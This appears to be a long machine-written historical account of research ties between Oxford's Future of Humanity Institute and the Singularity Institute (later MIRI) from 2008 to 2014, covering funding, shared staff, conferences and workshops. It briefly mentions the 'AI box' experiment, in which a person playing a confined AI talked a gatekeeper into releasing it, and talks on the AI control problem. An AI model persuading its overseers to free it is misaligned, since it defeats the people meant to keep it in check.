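# Research collaboration between Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute, 2008–2014

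## What were the two institutes, and what linked them by 2008?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and he directed it until it closed in April 2024. The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit in California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence (AI), founded it with two others in 2000, and they hoped to build an AI that would surpass humans and benefit them. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Between 2008 and 2014 the two organisations shared people, held joint discussions, wrote papers together and contributed to the same books. In 2008 each had only a handful of paid staff, and the dangers they worried about did not yet belong to any established academic discipline.

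### The basic ideas

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity could become. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but an existential one only if the survivors could never recover. Bostrom was writing about such risks as early as 2001, and Tom Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that he was already discussing the dangers of nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

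An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. If researchers built a program as good as they are at designing AI, it could design a program better at the task than itself, and that program could do the same. The time between one level of ability and the next might then shrink from years to months or less. The "singularity" in the Singularity Institute's name referred to the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, whether or not an intelligence explosion produced it.

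"Friendly AI" was the Singularity Institute's term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humans. Much of the difficulty is in keeping them that way, since a program that rewrites itself could lose or distort the goals its makers gave it.

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed computer model that behaves as a particular brain does. Researchers would build the model by scanning the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections. In principle this could produce a machine with human abilities even if nobody understood how intelligence works.

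### An institute inside a university

FHI owed its start to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, according to Ough the largest donation the university had ever received. Bostrom had learnt of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and put his case to the university's development office. A small portion of the gift went to FHI through what was then the James Martin 21st Century School, enough to employ a few people for three years. The school, later renamed the Oxford Martin School, says in *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) that it funded FHI from 2005 to 2015.

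Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, joined FHI in January 2006 as one of its first recruits and later wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Sandberg (2024) counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. They shared an office building with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, within which FHI had more or less developed. Unusually for a university, they had no teaching duties, but their contracts were temporary and outside faculty members sat on the panels that appointed them.

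Funding shaped much of what FHI studied. The European Union funded its first major project, ENHANCE, from 2006 to 2008. The project dealt with the ethics and social effects of human enhancement, and Oxford's part concerned ways of improving cognition. Sandberg recalls that staff felt strongly constrained to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, and that they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books.

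FHI spent its remaining time on the subjects that would later bring it close to the Singularity Institute. In May 2007 it held a workshop on whole brain emulation, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a technical roadmap. According to Sandberg, AI was among the risks that most worried the staff, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research. He says this changed in the years after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

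### An institute without one

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 as an engineering project. Its first official purpose, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* takes from the institute's tax forms, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". That wording lasted until 2006. In 2001 the institute started work on Flare, its own programming language for AI, which it abandoned two years later. Between 2000 and 2003, by the same account, Yudkowsky came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Anyone who believes this and wants to build such a machine has to solve the problem of its goals first, and the institute's best-known work is about that problem. In February 2005 the institute moved from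 the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, closer to the technology industry and its money.

The Singularity Institute relied on a few private donors. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, found that three people gave a total of $323,000 in 2007: the investor Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The other regular income came from the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference that the institute had founded in 2006 with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and that charged admission from 2008. According to ProPublica's digest of the tax returns, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, contributions made up 83 per cent of the institute's 2010 revenue of $914,898, and the category that covers the Summit supplied the rest. The institute reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, and its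 assets would not have covered another year of work at the current rate of spending.

The sale of the Summit also explains the change of name. Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the conference late in 2012, and the Singularity Institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that a new name was part of the agreement. MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January 2013, mainly to stop people confusing it with Singularity University. Researchers had also told the institute that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan, and the new name suited a shift toward technical research. "Singularity Institute" is therefore the right name for anything before January 2013 and "MIRI" for anything later.

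The organisation's online archive uses its new name too early. The July 2012 newsletter on MIRI's website is now addressed to "Friends of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", half a year before the organisation took that name, though a few uses of "SI" remain further down. *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012), a web post from the same month, quotes the same fundraising text with "the Singularity Institute" still in it. MIRI's index of its posts shows the new name in the newsletters for September and November 2012 but the old one in December's, so somebody evidently substituted the new name throughout the old pages and missed some. Timelines Wiki dates the change to 2012, a year too early.

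### Money, staff and standing around 2009

The two institutes had budgets of similar size despite their different settings. Kaj Sotala (2011), in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, compared the two to decide where to donate. The Singularity Institute had revenue of $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009. FHI had about $711,000 for the year from October 2008.

The FHI figure is a rough estimate by David Althaus, who explained his method in the comments under Sotala's post. FHI's annual report listed about £231,000 in donations and stated that about half of the budget came from donors and half from the James Martin School. Althaus doubled the donations to get £462,000 and converted the total into dollars. The total would be about £513,000 if donors supplied 45 per cent of the budget, and about £420,000 if they supplied 55 per cent. Even the lower figure leaves FHI slightly ahead at the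 exchange rate Althaus used. Not all of that money went on research. Carl Shulman, who worked with both institutes, pointed out in the same discussion that FHI had to pay the university for facilities and probably high rent, as well as paying for conferences, travel and pensions.

The two institutes also had similar numbers of staff. The Singularity Institute paid salaries to three people in 2008 and three in 2009. In its report on 2008–2010, which Sotala quotes, FHI complained that for half of those two years its only research staff had been Bostrom and Sandberg, with one colleague on maternity leave and another who had only just started.

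The two institutes differed in academic standing. Sotala found that the 22 journal articles FHI singled out from 2008–2010 had received 59 citations, while the Singularity Institute's 15 papers from the same years had received one. The gap is real, but it is weaker evidence about AI research than it might seem, because 39 of FHI's citations were to a single paper on cognitive enhancement, and an early draft of that paper had been on Bostrom's website since 2006. Sotala also acknowledged that citation counts so soon after publication are a crude measure. FHI staff had also given 95 invited lectures and conference presentations and made about 100 media appearances since January 2009.

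The Singularity Institute had a popular following instead. Its Summits drew large audiences, and Yudkowsky had written the Sequences, about a million words of essays on rationality. Sotala thought the essays might have more impact than all the papers of both institutes combined. But the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) told the institute in an interview that it saw little there it would call "impressive", meaning something that many had tried and few had managed.

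Luke Muehlhauser, then on the Singularity Institute's staff, replied to Sotala that the two organisations were complementary. He said that Oxford gave FHI credibility, while independence let the Singularity Institute do "weird things" that brought in new people. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, since the alternative was that donors should choose FHI, but his account describes the resources of each fairly well.

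### From the Extropians to Overcoming Bias

The people behind the two institutes had moved in the same circles before FHI existed. In the 1990s Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human biology and lifespans. Yudkowsky wrote for the same audience. On 1 January 2000 he posted a long document, "The Plan to Singularity", to the Extropians mailing list and two others. The first message on SL4, a list devoted to transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks, followed in February. Neither side therefore needed an introduction to the other's subject when FHI opened, although a shared mailing list proves only that they had the opportunity to read one another. By 2005 Yudkowsky was writing chapters for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, and he spoke at the Oxford conference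 that accompanied its publication in 2008.

The first lasting project that people from both institutes made together was the blog Overcoming Bias, which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started on 20 November 2006. Hanson was a research associate of FHI, a formal but unpaid affiliation. The blog covered systematic errors in reasoning and ways to avoid them. The topic suited FHI, whose staff had a main interest in how to think well about highly uncertain matters. Sandberg lists the blog among FHI's own outreach.

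Hanson ran Overcoming Bias with FHI's support, and Yudkowsky was one of its invited writers. Timelines Wiki's page about MIRI wrongly credits him with founding the blog. Its *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* reproduces a list of 21 contributors from one of the blog's earliest archived versions. The list includes Bostrom, Sandberg, Hanson, the FHI research fellows Rebecca Roache and Nicholas Shackel, Yudkowsky and Shulman. It also includes economists and philosophers with no evident tie to either institute, so the blog was not a joint project of the two.

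Yudkowsky became very prolific. MIRI dates his Sequences to 2006–2009, so most of them are older than LessWrong, the website readers now associate them with. LessWrong opened in February 2009 as a group blog and discussion forum on the same themes, and Yudkowsky was the main force behind it. By the end of 2010 it had received more than a million unique visitors.

FHI appeared as a sponsor of LessWrong, and both institutes listed the site among their achievements. Sotala could not tell what FHI had contributed, so he counted LessWrong as the Singularity Institute's alone. Shulman replied that the contribution was "Primarily endorsement, a link, and Robin Hanson's writing on Overcoming Bias", and that Hanson's position was unpaid. He mentioned no grant, staff time or editorial role. The sponsorship therefore consisted of Oxford's name and the audience Hanson's blog had already gathered. Sandberg,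 writing a history from the Oxford side, claims little more, and calls Overcoming Bias a seed from which LessWrong grew.

Supporters of the two institutes soon began comparing them on the site, and Bostrom joined in. In a comment that Sotala quoted in 2011, Bostrom answered the complaint that FHI worked on too many topics. He wrote that FHI had too little unrestricted money and so had to seek academic grants that required less relevant work. If he could choose freely, he expected his choice of research to coincide "pretty well" with what someone who shared the Singularity Institute's outlook would want. Bostrom was addressing possible donors, many of whom already gave to the Singularity Institute, so he had good reason to stress the agreement. But Sandberg gives the same account of FHI's early finances, and both men had discussed the risks of AI for years before anyone paid them to study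 the subject.

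## Who worked for both institutes, and who paid them?

As far as the records show, the AI researcher Daniel Dewey was the only person who moved from research at the Singularity Institute to a salaried post at FHI between 2008 and 2014. A few others held formal positions at both institutes at some time, though usually at least one of the positions was unpaid. The other collaborators visited Oxford or wrote papers with people from the other institute, but never joined it.

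FHI employed its research fellows but not its research associates, such as Robin Hanson. LessWrong Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* names two other associates, the philosopher Toby Ord and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. In the comments under *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a reader pointed out that associates were unsalaried according to FHI's annual report for 2008–09. Another reader explained there that George Mason University paid Hanson and that an Oxford college paid Ord for teaching. The same reader added that in some cases the money went "the other way", which presumably means that associates gave to FHI. Even one commenter who followed both institutes closely counted Rebecca Roache and Eric Mandelbaum as associates, although both had been salaried fellows.

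The Singularity Institute used the word "fellow" more loosely. It had salaried research fellows and, from 2009, a Visiting Fellows Program for students who wrote papers and gave talks. It also had its own research associates.

Salaries at the two institutes were similar. An early FHI budget listed a research fellow at about £45,000 a year and Nick Bostrom at about £50,000, or roughly $77,000 at 2009 exchange rates. *SIAI*, the review of the Singularity Institute's tax filings, put Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 pay at $95,000. Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had paid him for January 2010 early, so his normal salary was nearer $88,000.

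### Carl Shulman

Carl Shulman had the longest connection with both institutes. According to *Carl Shulman*, a short 2021 biography on the EA Forum, he has a philosophy degree from Harvard, attended law school at New York University, and worked at a law firm and an investment company. He knew Yudkowsky by August 2005, when he took part in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried, by conversation alone, to persuade Shulman, the human gatekeeper, to let it out. Timelines Wiki counts the result as a win for Yudkowsky.

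Shulman started writing for Overcoming Bias in December 2006. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates his first formal papers to 2009, when he had three at conferences on computing and philosophy. The review of the tax filings lists all three as work by the Singularity Institute's fellows, which is the earliest evidence that he worked there. This doesn't establish when his salary began, because the institute paid only three people a salary in 2009 and its list of fellows also included visiting ones.

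The Singularity Institute went on to pay Shulman for years, and was still paying him in 2013, after it had become MIRI. Most of his work was strategy research, the study of how advanced AI may arrive and what people could do now to improve the outcome. FHI was moving toward the same subject, and Shulman worked with its staff while the Singularity Institute paid him. He wrote a conference paper with Anders Sandberg in 2010 and journal papers with Bostrom that appeared in 2012 and 2014. Early in 2012 he spent two weeks in Oxford and worked on strategy with people at FHI almost every day, though nothing suggests that FHI paid him for it.

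At about the same time, in early 2012, Shulman had a third role as director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good through their careers. He wrote five articles for its blog in January and February. This work may have been part of his job at the Singularity Institute, since Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director from 2011 to 2015, had listed behind-the-scenes work with 80,000 Hours among its achievements. In October 2012 Shulman also became a regular writer on Overcoming Bias, because Hanson wanted more time to write a book.

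It is unclear when Shulman became an FHI research associate. The earliest dated document that gives him the title is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman, August 19, 2016* (2016), which contains notes of an interview by Muehlhauser, who by then worked for the grant-making organisation. The affiliation therefore began by August 2016, but possibly after 2014, so Shulman may have had no Oxford title during the years of closest collaboration. FHI published a technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2013, but writing a report for FHI did not require a post there. Associates were unpaid, so the start date matters more for his academic standing than for his income.

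### Daniel Dewey and Stuart Armstrong

Sandberg writes that FHI hired Armstrong and Dewey as technical AI safety researchers "in 2011 and 2012". By then Bostrom's book was drawing FHI toward AI, and the institute could afford more staff. In November 2012 FHI's project manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told John Maxwell IV, who wrote *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that the full-time research team had grown to seven, the largest it had ever been.

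Dewey's earlier position is less certain. In MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute thanked him for his recent research, together with Yudkowsky, Shulman and five others. He may already have been in Oxford by then. The preceding sentence was about the institute's research fellows and research associates, and Dewey could have been either, so it is not clear that the institute ever paid him. In September 2014 he published an appeal for donations to FHI on LessWrong, where many of MIRI's supporters gathered.

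Armstrong's career raises a problem of dates. Timelines Wiki has him joining FHI in September 2011, which agrees with Sandberg. But a LessWrong post, *link dump future of humanity institute technical reports*, cites his "Utility Indifference" as an FHI technical report from 2010. (The title refers to a way of altering an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a chosen event.)

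Both dates can be right, because Armstrong seems to have written for FHI before he had a job there. People could write technical reports for FHI without being its employees, as Shulman did in 2013 while MIRI was paying him. FHI did not count Armstrong among its few research staff in its report on 2008–2010. It must have written that passage around August 2010, because Mandelbaum, the newest of the staff, had arrived in June and been in post for two months. In September 2011 a commenter under Kaj Sotala's comparison of the two institutes counted Armstrong as one of FHI's three regular researchers. He might have taken a smaller post late in 2010, but 2011 is the best date for his appointment as a research fellow.

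The timing also fits FHI's finances. In 2011 the Oxford Martin School agreed to a second large round of funding, for a programme directed by Bostrom on the impacts of future technology. The programme opened in September, the month Armstrong apparently started.

No document shows that Armstrong was on the Singularity Institute's staff before he went to FHI. Rice's *AI Watch*, a database of people and organisations in AI safety, lists a position for him at MIRI as well as one at FHI, but with no title or dates. The Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography, *Dr. Stuart Armstrong*, mentions only FHI. It describes his research as formal decision theory, the risks and possibilities of AI, the long-term potential of intelligent life, and anthropic probability, which concerns what observers can infer from the fact that they exist. The first two were also central to the Singularity Institute's work,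 so he had reason to work with its staff without joining it.

### Bostrom and Hanson

Bostrom probably advised the Singularity Institute at some point, but the evidence is thin. Rice lists him among people who have held a position at MIRI but doesn't say what it was. His name appears near those of Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, who supported the institute but were not on its research staff. The list also seems to run roughly from recent staff back to the founders, which would date Bostrom's position to the early or mid-2000s.

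Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* opens with a list of positions that covers only Oxford, Yale and the research organisation he founded in 2024. That counts against a salaried job at the Singularity Institute. It is little evidence either way about an advisory seat, because academics often leave advisory roles out of a list of jobs.

Rice's database lists Nick Beckstead among people with no affiliation to any organisation, although Timelines Wiki, which Rice also hosts, describes him as an FHI research fellow in 2013 and 2014. An entry in the database is a sign that somebody once found a link, but it does not show when the link existed, and a missing entry does not prove that there was no link.

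Hanson's associateship at FHI is much better supported, since Sandberg, the LessWrong Wiki and Shulman all mention it. Rice also lists Hanson as having a position at MIRI, again with no title or date. Unlike Shulman and Dewey, Hanson had a university salary that made him independent of both institutes.

### Visitors and co-authors

Paul Christiano, a young theoretical computer scientist, was a research associate of the Singularity Institute by early 2012. That summer he was one of the main organisers of a camp for mathematically gifted school students, which the institute co-sponsored. Rice also lists him at FHI, but it is unclear whether this link began before 2015.

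Katja Grace joined Overcoming Bias with Shulman in 2012. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting project, listed her affiliation as MIRI in July 2015. Rice lists her at both institutes, and Timelines Wiki describes her and her co-authors on a 2017 paper as affiliated with FHI. Her Oxford connection may therefore have begun after the collaboration described here.

Owain Evans was a visitor during these years. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows him at an FHI seminar on the limits of technological progress in May 2012, when he was a doctoral student in philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He took part in the discussions between the two institutes at about that time. MIT's *Former Members* records his move to a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford in 2015, and Timelines Wiki places the post at FHI. No source lists him as an employee of the Singularity Institute.

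Beckstead was at FHI from June 2013 to November 2014. His known link with MIRI is through Shulman, with whom he wrote an article on choosing charitable causes in November 2013. The Singularity Institute hired Sotala as a full-time research fellow in 2012, a year after he had compared the two institutes as a possible donor. He stayed in Helsinki and worked with Armstrong on a study of AI predictions, but had no post at FHI. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also each wrote a paper with Bostrom without joining FHI.

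The table ranks ties from strongest to weakest: salary, formal affiliation, advisory role, visit and co-authorship.

| Person | Strongest shared tie | FHI role and dates | Singularity Institute or MIRI role and dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | Salary at FHI after research for the other institute | Research fellow from 2012 | Fellow or associate, by September 2012 | Sandberg; MIRI |
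| Carl Shulman | Salary at MIRI, affiliation at FHI | Research associate by August 2016 | Fellow by 2009, salaried for years | Open Philanthropy; *SIAI* |
| Stuart Armstrong | Salary at FHI, unknown position at MIRI | Research fellow from September 2011 | Position undated | Timelines Wiki; Rice |
| Robin Hanson | Formal affiliation | Unpaid research associate by 2011 | Position undated | *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*; Rice |
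| Paul Christiano | Formal affiliation | Position undated | Research associate by early 2012 | Rice, for FHI |
| Katja Grace | Formal affiliation, perhaps after 2014 | Position undated | At MIRI by July 2015 | Rice; AI Impacts |
| Nick Bostrom | Advisory role, probable | Director, 2005–2024 | Position undated | Bostrom; Rice |
| Owain Evans | Visit | At a seminar in May 2012; researcher from 2015 | None known | Sandberg; Timelines Wiki |
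| Nick Beckstead | Co-authorship with Shulman | Research fellow, June 2013 to November 2014 | None known | Timelines Wiki; *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* |
| Kaj Sotala | Joint study with Armstrong | None known | Research fellow from 2012 | MIRI |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Co-authorship with Bostrom | None known | Executive director, 2011–2015 | Bostrom; Timelines Wiki |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-authorship with Bostrom | None known | Co-founder in 2000, then researcher | Bostrom; Timelines Wiki |

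### Did either institute pay the other?

There is no evidence that money passed between the two institutes. The review of the Singularity Institute's tax filings from 2002 to 2009 mentions grants in the early years, all to Yudkowsky for his work on AI, but no payment to FHI. The review stops before the years of closest contact, so it cannot rule out a later payment.

Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20 per cent to the insurance company Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. The Martin School gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012–2014. Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on risks to the insurance system. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. These sums account for nearly all of FHI's income, so it could not have received a large grant from the Singularity Institute.

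Sandberg does not name the private donors, and FHI withheld the names of its three main philanthropists from its 2008–09 report. One of them gave £161,308, more than two-thirds of that year's donations. Some of these people may also have supported the Singularity Institute, but a shared donor would not mean that one institute had funded the other. A small payment for travel or a workshop could also go unnoticed in totals of this size.

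No document shows anyone drawing pay from both institutes at once. Shulman is the obvious candidate, but his only recorded FHI title was unpaid. Dewey's two roles may have overlapped for some months in 2012, but it is unknown whether the Singularity Institute was also paying him then.

The Singularity Institute supported FHI's research indirectly by paying Shulman while he worked with Bostrom and Sandberg. A commenter in 2011 put the cost of a postdoctoral researcher at FHI at about $200,000 for two years, including office space and travel. At that rate, Shulman's two weeks in Oxford were worth only about $4,000, but his papers with Bostrom took far more of his time, and MIRI staff later spent hours on Bostrom's book. FHI supported the Singularity Institute in the same way, by paying Armstrong while he worked with Sotala on the study of AI predictions.

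## Where did their researchers meet?

Oxford and Berkeley are more than 5,000 miles apart, so researchers from the two institutes met mainly at conferences and on visits. FHI organised the meetings that mattered most for joint work, and the Singularity Institute sent speakers to them. The Singularity Institute's own Summits drew larger crowds, but few people from Oxford attended.

### Global catastrophic risks, July 2008

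Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's Global Catastrophic Risks conference, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. AI was only one of several topics, and Sandberg remembers it mainly as a milestone in building an academic community around such risks. On 21 July FHI joined the Policy Foresight Programme, another Oxford group, for a day-long workshop on what governments could do about these risks.

During the conference, FHI asked participants in an informal questionnaire for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate was 5 per cent for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI, the same as for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, and 19 per cent for extinction from any cause. The participants had gathered for many different subjects, yet they already put AI among the gravest dangers. Their estimates are poor forecasts, because people who travel to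 a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most experts.

### Philosophy conferences and Singularity Summits

The European Computing and Philosophy conferences, which neither institute ran, were yearly meetings of philosophers and computer scientists. Shulman presented a paper on arms control and intelligence explosions at the July 2009 conference in Barcelona. At the next one, in Munich in October 2010, he and Sandberg presented a joint paper about what would follow if software, rather than hardware, were the last obstacle to human-level AI. It was one of the two institutes' first joint publications.

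People from FHI spoke at three of the seven Singularity Summits held between 2006 and 2012, according to the speaker lists on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. The Summits had about 25 speakers over two days and audiences that regularly passed 800. Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risks at Stanford in 2006. In New York in 2009, Sandberg presented FHI's roadmap for whole brain emulation and Hanson discussed how societies identify experts. In San Francisco in October 2012, Hanson described a society of emulated minds and Armstrong presented the joint study of AI predictions.

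A sceptical blogger for The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, called Sandberg's talk a hodgepodge rather than a roadmap, though he admitted he had been distracted while setting up to write. A conference of this size was better suited to meeting people than to working through an argument. In MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute reported that attendees had praised the conversation in the lobby as well as the programme.

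Smaller workshops accompanied at least two of the Summits. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Summit. The vast majority thought that brain emulation would offer a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

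Salamon gave several reasons why they might be right. Psychologists already know a good deal about human minds, so the people in charge could choose carefully whose brains to emulate and design institutions that gave the emulations reasons to cooperate. Emulations could also run fast and in many copies, which would help them monitor the less humanlike systems that came later. It is not known whether Sandberg took part in the poll.

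### The Winter Intelligence Conference, January 2011

The Winter Intelligence Conference was the first that FHI devoted explicitly to AI. According to FHI's published programme, the opening day, 14 January, dealt with a book on the unity of consciousness, and the second day covered kinds of intelligence that IQ tests ignore, such as those of groups and animals. The conference turned to the future of machine intelligence only on the Sunday, at Jesus College.

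That afternoon Bostrom gave a talk on the "control problem", or how to keep a superintelligent machine from acting against its makers' interests. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke next, about combining neuroscience and machine learning to build AGI. Yudkowsky closed the day with "Friendly AI: Why It's Not That Simple".

Hassabis had given a talk with almost the same title at the Singularity Summit five months earlier. Two other speakers in Oxford, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and the emulation researcher Randal Koene, had been at the 2009 Summit. The institutes were therefore inviting some of the same people even in years when nobody from FHI spoke at a Summit.

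Moshe Looks, who worked on AGI at Google, also spoke that Sunday. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Singularity Institute, recalled to GiveWell (2011) that Looks had told AI developers they "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says", however annoying it was to admit that he was right. Tallinn was explaining to the charity evaluator why the institute deserved support, so he had a reason to pick out the compliment.

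FHI polled the audience on the same day. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, a response rate of about 41 per cent, so FHI must have approached roughly 85 people. The median respondent expected a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050, according to AI Impacts. The poll was small, and people who attend a Sunday event on the future of AI are likely to expect more from AI than the average computer scientist does.

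The Monday workshop was probably the most useful part for the Singularity Institute. FHI required participants to read about 125 pages of the manuscript that became Bostrom's *Superintelligence* beforehand. They met in the boardroom of the Ashmolean Museum for four 90-minute sessions, on the lead-up to an intelligence explosion, the powers a superintelligence would have, the dynamics of the change and its default outcomes. After a ten-minute opening, most of each session was free for discussion. The finished book has chapters on the last three of these subjects.

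Sandberg writes that the manuscript circulated among people attending the conference. According to the programme, FHI sent out only part of it, and only for the workshop, which was full. The programme does not list the participants, but Yudkowsky was probably there, since he had spoken until 6:45 the evening before and would have been an obvious person to invite. If so, he could comment on the book's main arguments more than three years before it came out.

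### The workshop after the 2011 Summit

In October 2011 the Singularity Institute followed its New York Summit with a two-day workshop on strategy. The main question was whether humanity should speed up the technologies needed for whole brain emulation. The organisers used expert elicitation, which means asking informed people for probability estimates and treating the answers as evidence. In a short report early in 2012, the institute gave the group's "collective best guess" but acknowledged many shortcomings in the exercise's design.

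The group estimated a roughly 14 per cent chance of a good outcome, or "win", if AI built from scratch came first. The estimate covered all such AI, including AI whose makers had not tried to make it Friendly. It was unclear what counted as a win, and one reader asked whether the estimate included partial successes, such as an AI that filled the universe with pleasure and nothing else. A broad definition could raise the estimate without improving humanity's prospects.

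The workshop's participants saw difficulties with favouring emulation, even for someone who thinks AI built from scratch has only a 14 per cent chance of going well. They thought that neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain, would probably arrive before a full emulation, because engineers can learn how some simpler parts of the brain work and apply that knowledge long before they can copy the whole organ. A push for emulation could therefore produce a brain-inspired AI that had neither a human personality nor a design its makers fully understood.

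The other difficulty was time, which the group treated as the tiebreaker. If work on emulation had any effect on when machine superintelligence arrived, it would make it arrive sooner. That would leave less time to solve the problem of Friendly AI and so lower the chance of a win. The group concluded that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation.

This advice is compatible with the 2009 poll, although it seems to reverse it. An emulation could be safer than other kinds of AI if it came first, but trying to make it come first could still do harm by producing neuromorphic AI or by shortening the time available. The 2009 participants judged which route was safer, whereas the question in 2011 was whether to push for one of them.

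Readers of the report saw that the argument about time also applied to AI built from scratch. The institute's staff agreed and said they had already recommended holding back dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. One reader had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because progress there seemed as likely to help people build an unfriendly AI as a friendly one. Another replied that anyone who gave up the theory of Friendly AI would lose by default.

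They also disagreed about what a world with emulations would be like. A group that led the field could run its researchers at high speed, giving them thousands of subjective years to work on Friendly AI. But rival AI projects could use emulations too, so the safety researchers would gain little unless they had more of them than everyone else. The defender of emulation replied that the race would at least be fairer, since Friendly AI is much harder to build than AI in general and would need a large advantage today. A group that dominated emulation would also have little reason to hurry.

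It is unclear whether anyone from FHI attended the workshop. No one from FHI gave a talk at the Summit, so nobody from Oxford is known to have been in New York that week, though a researcher could have come for the workshop alone. Sandberg and Bostrom would have been natural people to consult because they had written the roadmap for emulation. Since their attendance is uncertain, the estimates are best attributed to the Singularity Institute and its guests, without assuming that Oxford agreed.

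### AGI-12 and AGI Impacts, December 2012

FHI's second Winter Intelligence Conference presented the two institutes' concerns to people who were trying to build AGI. AGI-12, the fifth annual conference on AGI, took place in Oxford in December 2012, and FHI ran a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI alongside it, at St Anne's College on 10 and 11 December. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, says he and Bostrom organised the academic side. Ó hÉigeartaigh handled the practical side, with help from Dewey and Armstrong among others. About 150 people took part in AGI-12, and the vast majority also attended the sessions on risk.

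FHI received 39 papers and accepted 11 after double-blind review. The two keynote speakers were the security expert Bruce Schneier and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had spoken at the 2007 Summit. Nine of the thirteen papers and talks appeared in a special volume of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2014. Müller dropped the word "impacts" from the volume's title because so many of the submissions were about dangers.

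One of the nine papers had authors from both institutes. Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh of FHI wrote it with Sotala of the Singularity Institute. They tested five famous predictions about AI and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. Sandberg contributed a paper on the ethics of brain emulation, including whether an emulated laboratory animal could suffer. Shulman had given a related talk, "Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?", but it is not in the volume. Its title suggests that the Singularity Institute was still interested in emulation despite the advice of 2011.

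The Singularity Institute had offered $1,000 for the best paper at either conference on how to develop safe designs or goals for AGI. It awarded this "Turing Prize" to Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors". The newsletter that reported the award also introduced Hibbard as one of the institute's four new research associates. The prize had drawn AGI researchers' attention to the problem and strengthened the institute's ties with one of them. Neither the prize nor Shulman's talk required FHI to share the organising with the institute, and none of the organisers Müller names was from there.

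FHI hosted another large conference, on the philosophy and theory of AI, in September 2013. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett attended. Sandberg mentions no one from MIRI. By then, MIRI had begun holding its own mathematics workshops in Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with existential risk, later thanked a "MIRIxOxford" workshop for its work on MIRI's technical agenda.

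### Private discussion

The conferences took up a few days a year, and much more of the exchange happened in private. In early 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that researchers at the two institutes and others such as Christiano and Evans had spent "thousands upon thousands of hours" in dialogue. Almost none of the resulting strategy work had appeared in print. He mentioned Shulman's two weeks in Oxford and a series of ten-hour strategy meetings the Singularity Institute had held that January.

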